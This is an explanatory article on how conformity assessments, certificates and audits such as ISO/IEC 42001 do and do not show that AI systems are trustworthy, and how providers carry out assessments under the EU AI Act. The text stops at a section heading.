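# Conformity assessment as evidence that AI systems are trustworthy, and how it fits with binding law

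## What conformity assessment is and when it counts as evidence

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets written requirements. A laboratory does this when it tests a kettle against an electrical safety standard, and a toy maker does it when it signs a declaration that its toys meet legal requirements. The practice developed for manufactured goods, where it spares each buyer and regulator from having to examine every product themselves. Companies that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) now produce the same kinds of test reports, audit reports, certificates and declarations for their systems. The people who receive these documents, such as a hospital buyer or a bank's risk officer, then have to decide what they prove.

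The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the standard vocabulary for conformity assessment. Their *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), usually cited as ISO/IEC 17000, defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any need or expectation that someone has stated, for instance in a regulation or a technical standard. Almost anything can be assessed, including a product, a service, a dataset, a claim or a person. An assessment can also show that the requirements are not fulfilled.

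Conformity assessment directly addresses whether a system met a stated requirement. The result helps show that the system is safe enough where people use it only if somebody chose the requirement well. It helps show that the system's maker has obeyed the law only if a law gives the result some effect. ISO/IEC 17000 does not define "conformity" on its own, and a note in it explains that the document does not address "compliance" either.

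### Forms of assessment, and who does the assessing

A test determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure, as when a laboratory runs a face-recognition system on 10,000 labelled photographs and counts the errors. In an inspection, an expert examines the thing and may rely on professional judgement where the requirement is general. An auditor gathers information and evaluates it against requirements fixed beforehand. The subject of an audit may be a product or the way an organisation runs itself, which is what ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, covers. ISO/IEC also distinguish verification, which confirms a claim about something that has already happened, such as a test score, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. Buyers of AI systems usually want validation but often receive verification.

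*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that tests and inspections supply the basis for an attestation, a separate statement that the thing assessed has met the requirements. None of these activities therefore produces a certificate by itself. An attestation is called a declaration when the maker issues it and a certification when an independent body does.

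A declaration can be as good evidence as an independent assessment. Carnahan and Phelps say regulators and buyers generally accept one when failures would do little harm, the law punishes makers who sell non-conforming products, or there is a way to get bad products off the market. For children's products, by contrast, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing. AI is hard to place under these conditions because a company can switch off a hosted model within minutes, but doing so does not undo the decisions the model has already influenced.

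The vocabulary of conformity assessment defines three kinds of assessor. A first-party assessor is the maker or other provider of the thing being assessed, or a consultant working under the maker's control. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the thing, such as a purchaser or a regulator that acts for consumers. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

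The ISO definition of "third-party" does not depend on who pays the assessor, which causes confusion in AI. In *Going pro?*, a study of people who assess AI systems for a living, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) call an assessor "second-party" if it has a contract with the company it assesses and "third-party" if it does not. An auditing firm that a developer hires and pays is therefore third-party under the ISO definition but second-party under theirs, and the term "third-party audit" in a press release could have either meaning. Who pays also matters in itself. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised EU law for leaving assessment to private bodies under contract to the providers they assess.

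Accreditation bodies check assessors and attest that they are competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. Accreditation covers only those activities, so a laboratory accredited to test X-ray tubes has not shown that it can test software that reads the images. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two European standards bodies, arranges conformity assessment in five levels. Level 5 covers the product and its requirements. Levels 4, 3 and 2 cover the rules for assessors, from the details of a particular scheme up to general competence, and level 1 covers the rules for accreditation bodies.

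According to Carnahan and Phelps, the accreditation bodies at level 1 declare their own compliance with the relevant standard, so the hierarchy ends in a first-party statement. Peer assessment, in which staff of similar bodies examine one another, adds some outside scrutiny. Each EU country also has a single national accreditation body with the standing of a public authority.

### The European model

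EU product law has combined these pieces in the same way since the 1980s. Earlier European directives were meant to contain the technical detail for each product, and negotiations took years. In 1985 the member states agreed on a "New Approach", in which the law would state only essential requirements, for example that a toy must not endanger the child who plays with it, and European standards bodies would work out the detail. Using those standards is voluntary, but following a harmonised standard (one written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal) gives a product a presumption of conformity. This means authorities take the product to meet the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The maker then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. How much outside scrutiny comes first depends on the product. A 2008 decision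 sets out procedures lettered A to H, which CEN/CENELEC describe one by one. Under module A the maker checks its own design and production. Under module H1 a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state, assesses the maker's quality system and examines the design. A CE mark is the maker's own claim, and in many product classes no outsider has tested it. The EU AI Act builds on this model.

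### What "trustworthy" means in the standards

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A working group in ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two bodies' joint committee on information technology, developed the wording by collecting existing uses of the term and identifying what they had in common. The definition is broad because it had to suit everyone, and it doesn't specify whose expectations count. For example, a bank and the people whose loan applications it rejects are both stakeholders in a credit-scoring system, but they may expect different things from it.

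In practice the standards break the idea into properties:

- **Safety:** the system does not injure people or damage things.
- **Accuracy:** its outputs are right often enough.
- **Robustness:** it keeps working when the inputs are unusual or degraded.
- **Fairness:** its errors do not fall mainly on one group.
- **Security:** it withstands attack.
- **Transparency:** users can find out what it does and where it fails.
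- **Human oversight:** a person can notice trouble and step in.

Documents differ in which properties they list for trustworthy AI. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the British research network Responsible Ai UK, finds broad agreement on the principles but no universally accepted definition. The properties can also conflict. For example, the white paper notes that more transparency sometimes reduces performance.

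There is no general pass mark for trustworthiness in AI. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), an overview of the subject, expressly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. European standards writers have addressed different aspects of trustworthiness separately. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists separate drafts for logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* has a further part on accuracy, and CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a separate draft on cybersecurity. A system could satisfy the accuracy standard and still be easy to attack, so a claim that it is "certified trustworthy" is incomplete without the property and the standard.

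Trust, unlike all of this, is an attitude that people hold, and they can trust a system that does not deserve it or distrust one that does. Responsible Ai UK says that trust depends on context and can change, and points out that chatbot users form false expectations of systems that sound human but fail in ways no human would. An assessor can examine whether a system deserves trust for some purpose, but finding out whether people then trust it requires a survey.

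### From requirement to reliance

Suppose a hospital is considering software that sorts chest X-rays so that radiologists see the urgent ones first, and the vendor provides a certificate. The hospital worries that the software could leave a patient with a collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue. To rely on the certificate as an answer to that worry, the hospital has to make several inferences, any of which could be wrong.

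The requirement may miss the hazard. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element. It does not ensure electrical safety, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. Similarly, a requirement for X-ray software might cover only average accuracy over all images. Collapsed lungs are rare, so the software could miss most of them and still have an excellent average. A requirement can also be too vague. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Fundamentals of and guidelines for conformity assessment schemes* (2025), a draft guide for people who design such schemes, allows requirements as general as "safe to use", but advises writing them as results with limits and tolerances where possible. Much of what people want from AI has not yet been specified that precisely, and Responsible Ai UK warn of assessments that turn into "box-ticking".

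Test evidence may not represent the system because, as the draft guide from ISO/IEC points out, test results pertain only to the items tested. A sample of kettles is a good guide to the batch because one kettle off the line is much like the next. Copies of software are identical, but their inputs vary. Results on a thousand images from one hospital's scanner may be a poor guide to how the software performs on another hospital's patients, and nobody can test every possible image. A CEN/CENELEC technical report says that, under the EU's earlier device directives, assessors expected makers of software medical devices to submit their whole quality system for assessment because software cannot be tested exhaustively. The report calls assessing the maker's processes the only way to ensure that such devices are safe. That seems too strong, since a test can still expose a bad system. A hospital relying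 on a process assessment must also infer that a well-run developer produces software that works well.

Someone then has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. ISO/IEC call this decision the defining activity of conformity assessment. It depends on the assessor's competence and impartiality, and on how much discretion the scheme allows. The draft guide warns that where assessors can choose their own methods, the assurance can differ significantly between assessments under the same scheme. Two vendors could therefore hold identical certificates after very unequal scrutiny. Tight rules prevent this, but they fit fewer products and are slow to incorporate better methods.

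The attestation that follows may cover the entire object of assessment, including everything the assessor never sampled. For the X-ray software, it might cover a whole product family, or a version released after the tests.

The last step is the hospital's own decision about what to conclude from the certificate. Certificates can become outdated, especially for software, which changes often. Schemes deal with this through surveillance, which means repeating some of the assessment at intervals to keep the statement valid. In the United States, for example, certifiers of radio transmitters must obtain samples from the supplier or the marketplace and check them again. Even a current certificate covers only the stated requirements, so a hospital that reads "certified" as "safe for our patients" is adding a claim that no assessor made. ISO/IEC also state that an attestation does not, of itself,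 provide any contractual or other legal guarantee.

If the hospital were 90% sure of each of these five steps, and the doubts were independent, it could be only about 59% sure that all five held. If any step fails, the certificate is no longer a reason to think the software is safe, although the software may still be safe.

### When a pass is evidence

Passing an assessment is evidence that a system is trustworthy only to the extent that an untrustworthy system would have failed. For example, a coffee pot with a dangerous heating element passes a test of its cord just as often as a good pot does, so the pass is no evidence that the element is safe.

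Some assumed numbers make the point exact. Call a system sound if it is in fact safe enough for the use in question. Say that 80% of the systems on offer are sound, and that a sound system passes the assessment 95% of the time. Let *u* be the share of unsound systems that also pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a system with a pass is sound:

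(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × *u*)

Everything turns on *u*. Here are two assessments of the same 1,000 systems, one lax and one strict:

| | Lax (*u* = 60%) | Strict (*u* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound systems that pass, of 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Unsound systems that pass, of 200 | 120 | 20 |
| Chance that a system with a pass is sound | 86% | 97% |
| Chance that a system that failed is sound | 33% | 18% |

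Before seeing any certificate, the buyer should have been 80% confident that the system was good. A pass from the lax assessment raises that to about 86%, and a pass from the strict one raises it to about 97%. Roughly one in seven certified systems is bad under the lax assessment, compared with one in thirty-nine under the strict one. Both assessments pass good systems at the same rate, so a vendor with a sound product would notice no difference between them. If *u*, the share of bad systems that pass, rose to 95%, the certificate would provide no evidence and the buyer's confidence would stay at 80%.

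The buyer's confidence after a pass also depends on their confidence before it. For a new kind of system, where the buyer can do no better than a 50% guess, a pass on the lax assessment raises confidence to 61%, and a pass on the strict one raises it to 90%.

An assessor's overall pass rate is a poor substitute for *u*. The lax assessment passes 88% of all applicants and the strict one 78%, a modest difference. Even a strict assessor would have a high pass rate if nearly all its clients were sound.

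Repeated attempts make even a strict assessment weaker evidence. Suppose a maker may try up to five assessors without fixing anything, each assessor has a 10% chance of passing an unsound system, and their verdicts are independent. An unsound system then has a 41% chance of passing at least once, while nearly all sound systems eventually pass. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which attempt produced it, and should be about 91% confident that the system is sound, down from 97% if only one attempt were allowed.

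## Reading an AI certificate or audit report

The same questions apply to a one-page certificate and to the audit report behind it: what did the assessor examine, against which criteria, how, when, and with how much confidence? It helps to take them in that order, because if the assessor examined the wrong thing for the buyer's purpose, the other answers can't make up for it.

### The object, the version and the criteria

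An assessor may have examined an organisation, one of its processes, a model (for instance, the trained component that turns an image into a score) or a whole system in a stated use. The hospital choosing X-ray software needs evidence about the whole system, used with scanners like its own. Announcements often put a product's name next to a certificate that concerns the company. ServiceNow, which sells business software, explains in a footnote to its announcement that the certificate covers only the management system "supporting ServiceNow AI".

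A certificate or report on a tested system should also give the model version and its settings, because an update can change the results. A management system certificate should give the edition of the standard and the version of the company's own list of controls.

An AI certificate or audit report should give the exact number of the standard used, because standards with similar numbers cover different things. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, ISO/IEC 42005 gives a method for assessing the impact of an individual system, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the auditors. Many vendors also hold a certificate for information security, ISO/IEC 27001, but the British certifier BSI warns that this does not automatically cover AI governance.

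The hospital should then look for a threshold that bad software would fail, such as "detects at least 95% of collapsed lungs." Bad software can still meet a requirement like "monitors detection performance," because it doesn't set a minimum level of performance.

### Method, assessor, dates and exclusions

*AI assessments*, a policy paper surveying the field by EY, an accounting firm that sells assessments, points out that some assessments end in an explicit opinion, while others only summarise the procedures the assessor performed and leave the reader to draw a conclusion. A reader should also check whether the assessor ran the system or only read documents and interviewed staff.

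The think tank CEPA notes that ISO writes standards but does not inspect companies or award certificates, so the phrase "ISO-certified" does not identify who issued the certificate. Better announcements name both the certifier and the body that accredited it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, names Schellman as its certifier and the ANSI National Accreditation Board as Schellman's accreditor. Microsoft names Mastermind and the International Accreditation Service for its Copilot assistant.

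A certifier's accreditation schedule lists the standards it may certify against. The *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) that UKAS, the British accreditation body, issued to Schellman cannot cover ISO/IEC 42001, which was not published until December 2023. A buyer therefore needs the current schedule. The buyer can often look up the certificate too. Google Cloud, for example, directs its customers to IAF CertSearch, an online register.

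The important dates are when the assessor last gathered evidence, when the certifier made its decision, and when the certificate expires. A certificate with two years left may rest on year-old evidence.

A scope statement rarely lists exclusions, so the reader has to infer them from what it includes. In November 2024, AWS announced certification for Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. The announcement gave customers no information about any other AWS service. AWS tells customers who build on its services that they remain responsible for their own scope, controls and proof of conformity, so an X-ray vendor whose software runs on Bedrock cannot claim Amazon's certificate as its own.

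Gaps in a compliance listing can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (28 July 2026) shows which security and privacy frameworks cover each product, and a blank cell means "not in scope or not applicable". The page does not list ISO/IEC 42001, although CEPA says OpenAI is certified to that standard. OpenAI may hold a certificate that the page omits, so a buyer who cares should ask to see it.

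### Limited and reasonable assurance

Some audit reports state a degree of assurance. The terms for these degrees come from accountancy, where ISAE 3000 (Revised) governs assurance work other than audits and reviews of historical financial information. EY suggests that an assurance provider could use that standard to evaluate a company's AI management against ISO/IEC 42001.

In a *reasonable* assurance engagement, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, though not to zero, and then gives an opinion that the company met the criteria in all material respects. In a *limited* assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company had failed to meet the criteria.

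The strength of an audit finding depends on how much the auditor checked. Suppose a company skipped a required test before 5% of its many software releases. An auditor who checks 20 releases chosen at random has a 36% chance of finding no skipped tests, and one who checks 60 has a 5% chance. Neither degree of assurance sets a sample size, so both auditors could truthfully write "we found no failures" on very different evidence.

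Certifiers follow different rules, which do not require a certificate to state either degree. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces these rules, which require the audit report to include a disclaimer that the audit relied on sampling. Some certifiers also put a warning on the certificate. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2021), which covers Google's quality management under an older standard, ISO 9001, states that it is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation.

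### Governance, conformity and performance

EY divides AI assessments into three kinds by what they examine. Each supports a different conclusion about the hospital's X-ray software.

| Kind | What the assessor examines | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Policies, processes and staff for managing AI | The vendor has people and procedures that could catch a fault | Whether they caught the faults in this product |
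| Conformity | Whether the system meets a law, standard or policy | The system met the stated requirements | Any hazard the requirements omit |
| Performance | How well the system does its job, usually in numbers | The software reached a given score on the test data | Other patients, scanners and versions |

EY uses "conformity assessment" more narrowly than ISO, whose term would cover all three of EY's kinds of assessment wherever someone has stated requirements beforehand. The kinds also overlap. The most important example, which EY itself gives, is an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, which examines governance and also checks conformity with a standard. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the word "conformity" in an announcement whether anyone assessed the product.

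A measurement in a performance assessment becomes a pass only when somebody sets a pass mark. If a report shows that the software found 88% of collapsed lungs but includes no pass mark, the hospital has to decide whether 88% is enough.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records that an organisation uses to control its AI work.

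The standard's requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which Schellman's *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024) explains one by one. The X-ray vendor would meet them roughly as follows. It examines its context, including whom its software affects, and decides what the management system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. In planning, staff assess the risks, such as a missed collapsed lung, and the possible effects on patients and society, then choose controls and set objectives. The vendor provides the people, skills and documents it needs, then carries out the plans. It monitors the results, audits itself and has management review the findings. When something fails, it corrects the failure and addresses the cause.

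An annex to the standard lists controls on matters such as data, documentation and suppliers. The organisation decides which ones it needs and, in a *statement of applicability*, gives its reasons for including or leaving out each one. Two certified companies can therefore use quite different controls. Google Cloud says that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Danny Manimbo, who runs Schellman's AI certification services, writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* (2026) that it does not regulate what AI systems produce or prescribe technical approaches. The standard sets no maximum error rate for X-ray software or for anything else.

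The organisation also proposes the scope. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from an auditing firm, advises clients to describe the AI roles, systems and activities under review and the departments and locations involved. The standard uses "organisation" flexibly, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, so the name on a certificate may suggest wider coverage than the scope provides.

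NABCB's checklist limits how narrowly a vendor can define the scope of its certification. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the vendor rents computing from a cloud company or hands work to a contractor, its risk assessment must address that dependence even though the supplier is outside the scope.

### How certification proceeds

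The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system on paper and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they look for evidence that the system operates and that the company follows its own policies and procedures. They interview staff, observe work and examine a sample of records. The company knows the dates in advance and can object to individual auditors.

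Auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a *nonconformity*, and someone other than the auditors makes the final decision on certification. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity. If the certifier can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2 of the audit, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. A company can therefore hold a new certificate while it still has known, uncorrected faults, and readers can find these only in the audit report.

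A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, starting within 12 months of the certification decision, but these audits need not cover the company's whole management system. A full recertification audit follows in the third year, before the certificate expires. Between audits, the company must promptly report major changes to its management system. The certifier can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, and it must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements.

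ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for the certifiers themselves:

- **Independence:** a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, may not carry out their internal audits, and may not outsource the certification work.
- **Experience:** each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for four years or more, and with AI for a year or more.
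- **Training:** each auditor needs at least 24 hours of relevant training, plus at least ten audit days or three management-system audits within the past five years.
- **Access:** the certifier must ask beforehand whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If it could not audit adequately without that material, the audit cannot take place until the client grants access.

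One year of work with AI is little experience for someone who has to judge a medical imaging company's risk assessment, but ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the audit team as a whole to know the client's technology and business sector. Experienced auditors are scarce at first, and until the end of 2027 the standard lets three information-security audits count in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits toward qualifying as a team leader. The access rule allows an audit in which nobody sees the source code, if the certifier judges that it can manage without it.

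### A real certificate

In April 2026 the certifier LL-C issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen. LL-C's *Certificate* (2026) is one page long. The on-site audit ended on 2 April, and LL-C made its certification decision on 9 April. The certificate is valid until 8 April 2029, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027.

The scope covers Auditdata's use of AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products", as well as in consulting services and internal processes. This use is "in accordance with" version 02 of the company's statement of applicability, dated 12 March 2026. The on-site audit ended three weeks later, so the auditors can have seen only a short record of the company working under that version, although earlier versions may have been much the same.

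The certificate names no AI product or model and gives no measure of how well anything works. Its scope consistently refers to using AI. A clinic that buys an Auditdata product with an AI feature could not tell whether the auditors had looked at how the company developed that feature, since "continual improvement of products" might or might not include it. The statement of applicability would help answer this, but the certificate gives only its version and date. The certificate also does not mention an accreditation body, any open nonconformities or the sample size.

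None of this suggests that LL-C or Auditdata did anything wrong. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certificate to identify the statement of applicability and to include a notice that the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. LL-C's certificate does both. A careful reader could learn from the notice alone that the certificate is not a judgement on a product.

### Why a certified company can sell a bad system

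Suppose the X-ray vendor decides that finding 70% of collapsed lungs is acceptable. It documents the decision, tests every release against that target, reports the results to management and meets the target each quarter. It could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 with software that no hospital should use. The standard doesn't stop a well-organised company from setting its targets too low, so in the earlier calculation, the share of unsound systems that pass could be high.

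Under the certification rules, a company may not put its management-system mark on a product, or refer to its certificate in a way that implies the certifier has certified a product. Some marketing comes close to implying this. In a product announcement, Google (2024) wrote that ISO 42001 "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". Read strictly, the sentence is about how Google works, but a customer could easily take it as a judgement on Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

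The certificate does not establish legal compliance either. A note in the rules states that a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit", and BSI says that ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. EN 18286, the European standard for quality management under the EU AI Act, is separate from ISO/IEC 42001.

### The case for certifying the organisation

Many failures of AI systems start well before anyone uses them. For example, a team may train a model on data that lacks some group of patients, nobody may repeat the tests after an update, or complaints from users may reach no one who can act on them. An audit of the organisation can find such faults while they are still easy to fix, even in products that nobody has thought to test. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the management system is effective, not just whether paperwork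 exists. The audit team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that allowed it.

Products also change faster than auditors can certify them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word and Excel, received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in March 2025. Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again* reports that an auditor renewed it in March 2026 and found no nonconformities. According to the Polish technology site CentrumXP, Copilot went between those dates from relying mainly on one family of OpenAI models to using GPT-5 and its successors as standard, with Anthropic's Claude models as an option. Test results from the first audit would have been of little use to a customer judging the product a year later. The management audit still applied because the areas it evaluates, listed in Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s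 Copilot trust test*, include risk assessment and supplier management, which govern how Microsoft brings in a new model.

That is a good argument for auditing management as well as products, but neither audit can replace the other. The auditor who found no nonconformities at Microsoft did not establish that Copilot's answers were right, with either the old models or the new ones. A vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives the hospital some reason to expect that the vendor will handle the next update in an orderly way. The hospital still needs test results to know whether the current version detects collapsed lungs, because the certificate is hardly any evidence of that.

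### Assessing one system directly

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Assessment Catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer focuses on a single AI application. Its long questionnaire covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors collect technical evidence for each criterion and use it to argue that the system meets the requirement.

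Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, used the catalogue to assess RIOT, an art installation that films visitors' faces and changes the course of a film according to the emotions it detects. The original emotion-recognition software was no longer being developed, so the researchers rebuilt it to be able to fix problems the assessment found. The rebuilt version failed at first because its data lacked the information on race and age needed to check fairness. Testing then revealed further weaknesses, including inconsistent performance, which a review of documents alone could have missed. After the researchers changed the data and the model, the system met the criteria for reliability and fairness.

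An assessment of this kind can answer questions that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit leaves open, because it covers an identifiable version of a system in a known use, and the system can fail on measured results. A reader would also need to notice its drawbacks. The researchers examined two of the six dimensions and, for lack of time, skipped others that carried the same medium risk. The same people built, repaired and assessed the system, so in ISO's vocabulary the result is a first-party declaration and not a certification, even if the title calls it one. Retraining the model would put the result out of date.

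Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework that EY describes, also assesses individual AI systems. It checks their performance against the developer's own claims and internationally accepted ethical principles. A buyer should read those claims first, because a developer can make the test easier by claiming less.

### Signs that a document proves less than it seems to

- The announcement names a product, but the certificate names a management system.
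- The criteria contain no threshold that a bad system would miss.
- The scope does not mention the system on offer, or mentions only the company's *use* of AI.
- The vendor will not show the statement of applicability or the audit report.
- The tested version is not the one on sale.
- The certificate belongs to a supplier, such as the cloud company whose services the product runs on.
- The certifier's accreditation does not list the standard in question.
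- The report describes procedures without a conclusion, or gives limited assurance where the buyer assumed reasonable.
- The system passed on some dimensions, and nobody assessed the rest.

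## Carrying out a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 extends the European model of product law to artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI and leaves most others alone. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, who must complete a conformity assessment before they sell a system in the EU or put it into service. In July 2026 EU lawmakers amended the Act through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act as it now stands.

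The Act uses "conformity assessment" more narrowly than ISO does. In the Act, it means demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils a specific set of requirements, most of them in Articles 9 to 15. Suppose, for example, that a software company has built a CV-screening tool that scores each applicant for a job and shows the recruiter the top twenty.

### Deciding whether the system is high-risk

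A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, for which EU law already requires a third-party assessment. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, policing and the courts. The employment entry includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers the CV tool.

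The provider makes this decision itself, and it may conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only converts CVs to a common format. A system that profiles people, such as a tool that scores job applicants, cannot qualify for this exemption. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The entry states which exemption the provider claims but not the grounds for it, because the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed the short summary of grounds that providers would have had to supply, so outsiders will find it harder to notice a bad claim.

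An employer can become a provider without meaning to, for example if its HR department sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. This gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so the employer takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original maker must then hand over documentation, describe known failures and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that overlooks this restriction could be required to give the authorities a technical file that it is unable to write.

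### Meeting the requirements

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Notice that the tool may mark down career breaks, reduce the problem, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10 | Use suitable data and examine it for bias | Check whether the past hiring decisions in the training data favoured one group |
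| 11 | Write technical documentation | Describe the design, data and tests in enough detail for an authority to judge them |
| 12 | Keep automatic logs | Record events so that staff can trace a fault later |
| 13 | Inform the deployer | Tell employers how accurate the tool is and where it does worse |
| 14 | Allow human oversight | Let a recruiter understand a score and overrule it |
| 15 | Be accurate, robust and secure | Cope with unusual layouts and with hidden text that applicants insert to raise their scores |

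None of these articles sets a pass mark. Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance to suit the system's purpose. Suppose that, among equally qualified applicants, the tool shortlists 30% of the men and 21% of the women, so the women's rate is 70% of the men's. A company that had set a minimum of 80% would have to fix the tool before proceeding, while one that had set 65% would not. Both companies would sign the same declaration on the day of sale, though an authority might later object that 65% was too low.

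Testing for bias can require data that companies normally avoid holding, such as applicants' ethnicity. The researchers who assessed the RIOT art installation could not check its fairness at first because they lacked such data. The amended Act lets providers process it if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

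Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures on thirteen matters, including design control, testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have done some of this work, but not all of it. In February 2026, replying to questions from the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had examined ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose and judged it unsuitable, partly because the standard and the Act define risk differently. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives, so losing a big customer counts as a risk. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

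The evidence goes into the technical documentation, which the company must keep for ten years. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's purpose, its main design choices, where the training data came from, the test reports and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

### Internal control, from the file to the sale

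Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. For every listed use except biometrics, the provider does so itself, following the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the AI system match the documentation.

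If the company is satisfied that the tool complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the tool's compliance. It adds the CE mark, which may be digital for software, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. The entry includes the intended purpose, a brief description of the data and operating logic, the declaration and the instructions for use. The company does not have to upload its test reports, but Article 13 requires it to state the tool's level of accuracy in the instructions, where an employer comparing tools can look for it.

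A provider can start selling the CV tool without anyone outside the company having examined it, because no notified body takes part and registration is not an approval. The first outsider to examine it may be a careful customer, or a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) that asks for the file after a complaint. Buyers can tell which route a provider took by looking at the CE mark. If a notified body was involved, its identification number follows the mark, but a CV tool will normally have no number.

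### Biometric systems and regulated products

The biometric entry in Annex III covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. Providers of these systems may choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have applied harmonised standards or *common specifications*. The Commission can write common specifications when the standards bodies do not produce the standards needed. A provider that has applied no such standard, or only part of one, must go to a notified body under Annex VII. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

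For the CV tool, by contrast, the route is the same whether or not standards exist. The Commission may extend the Annex VII procedure to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

The hospital's X-ray software follows a third route. EU law on medical devices already requires a notified body for most diagnostic software, and the provider follows the same procedure under the AI Act. The body also checks the software against the Act's AI requirements and assesses the Article 17 quality management system. Some of those requirements may not apply, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where sector law already protects people equally well. Lawmakers removed machinery from this route altogether, so only a few of the Act's articles apply to it directly.

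In other sectors, a manufacturer can avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards for the product. For a product with high-risk AI, this option is available only if the manufacturer also follows harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. The amended Act adds that including a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to choose a third-party procedure. The two rules are compatible if the second preserves the sector's options and the first sets the condition for using them.

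### What a notified body may examine

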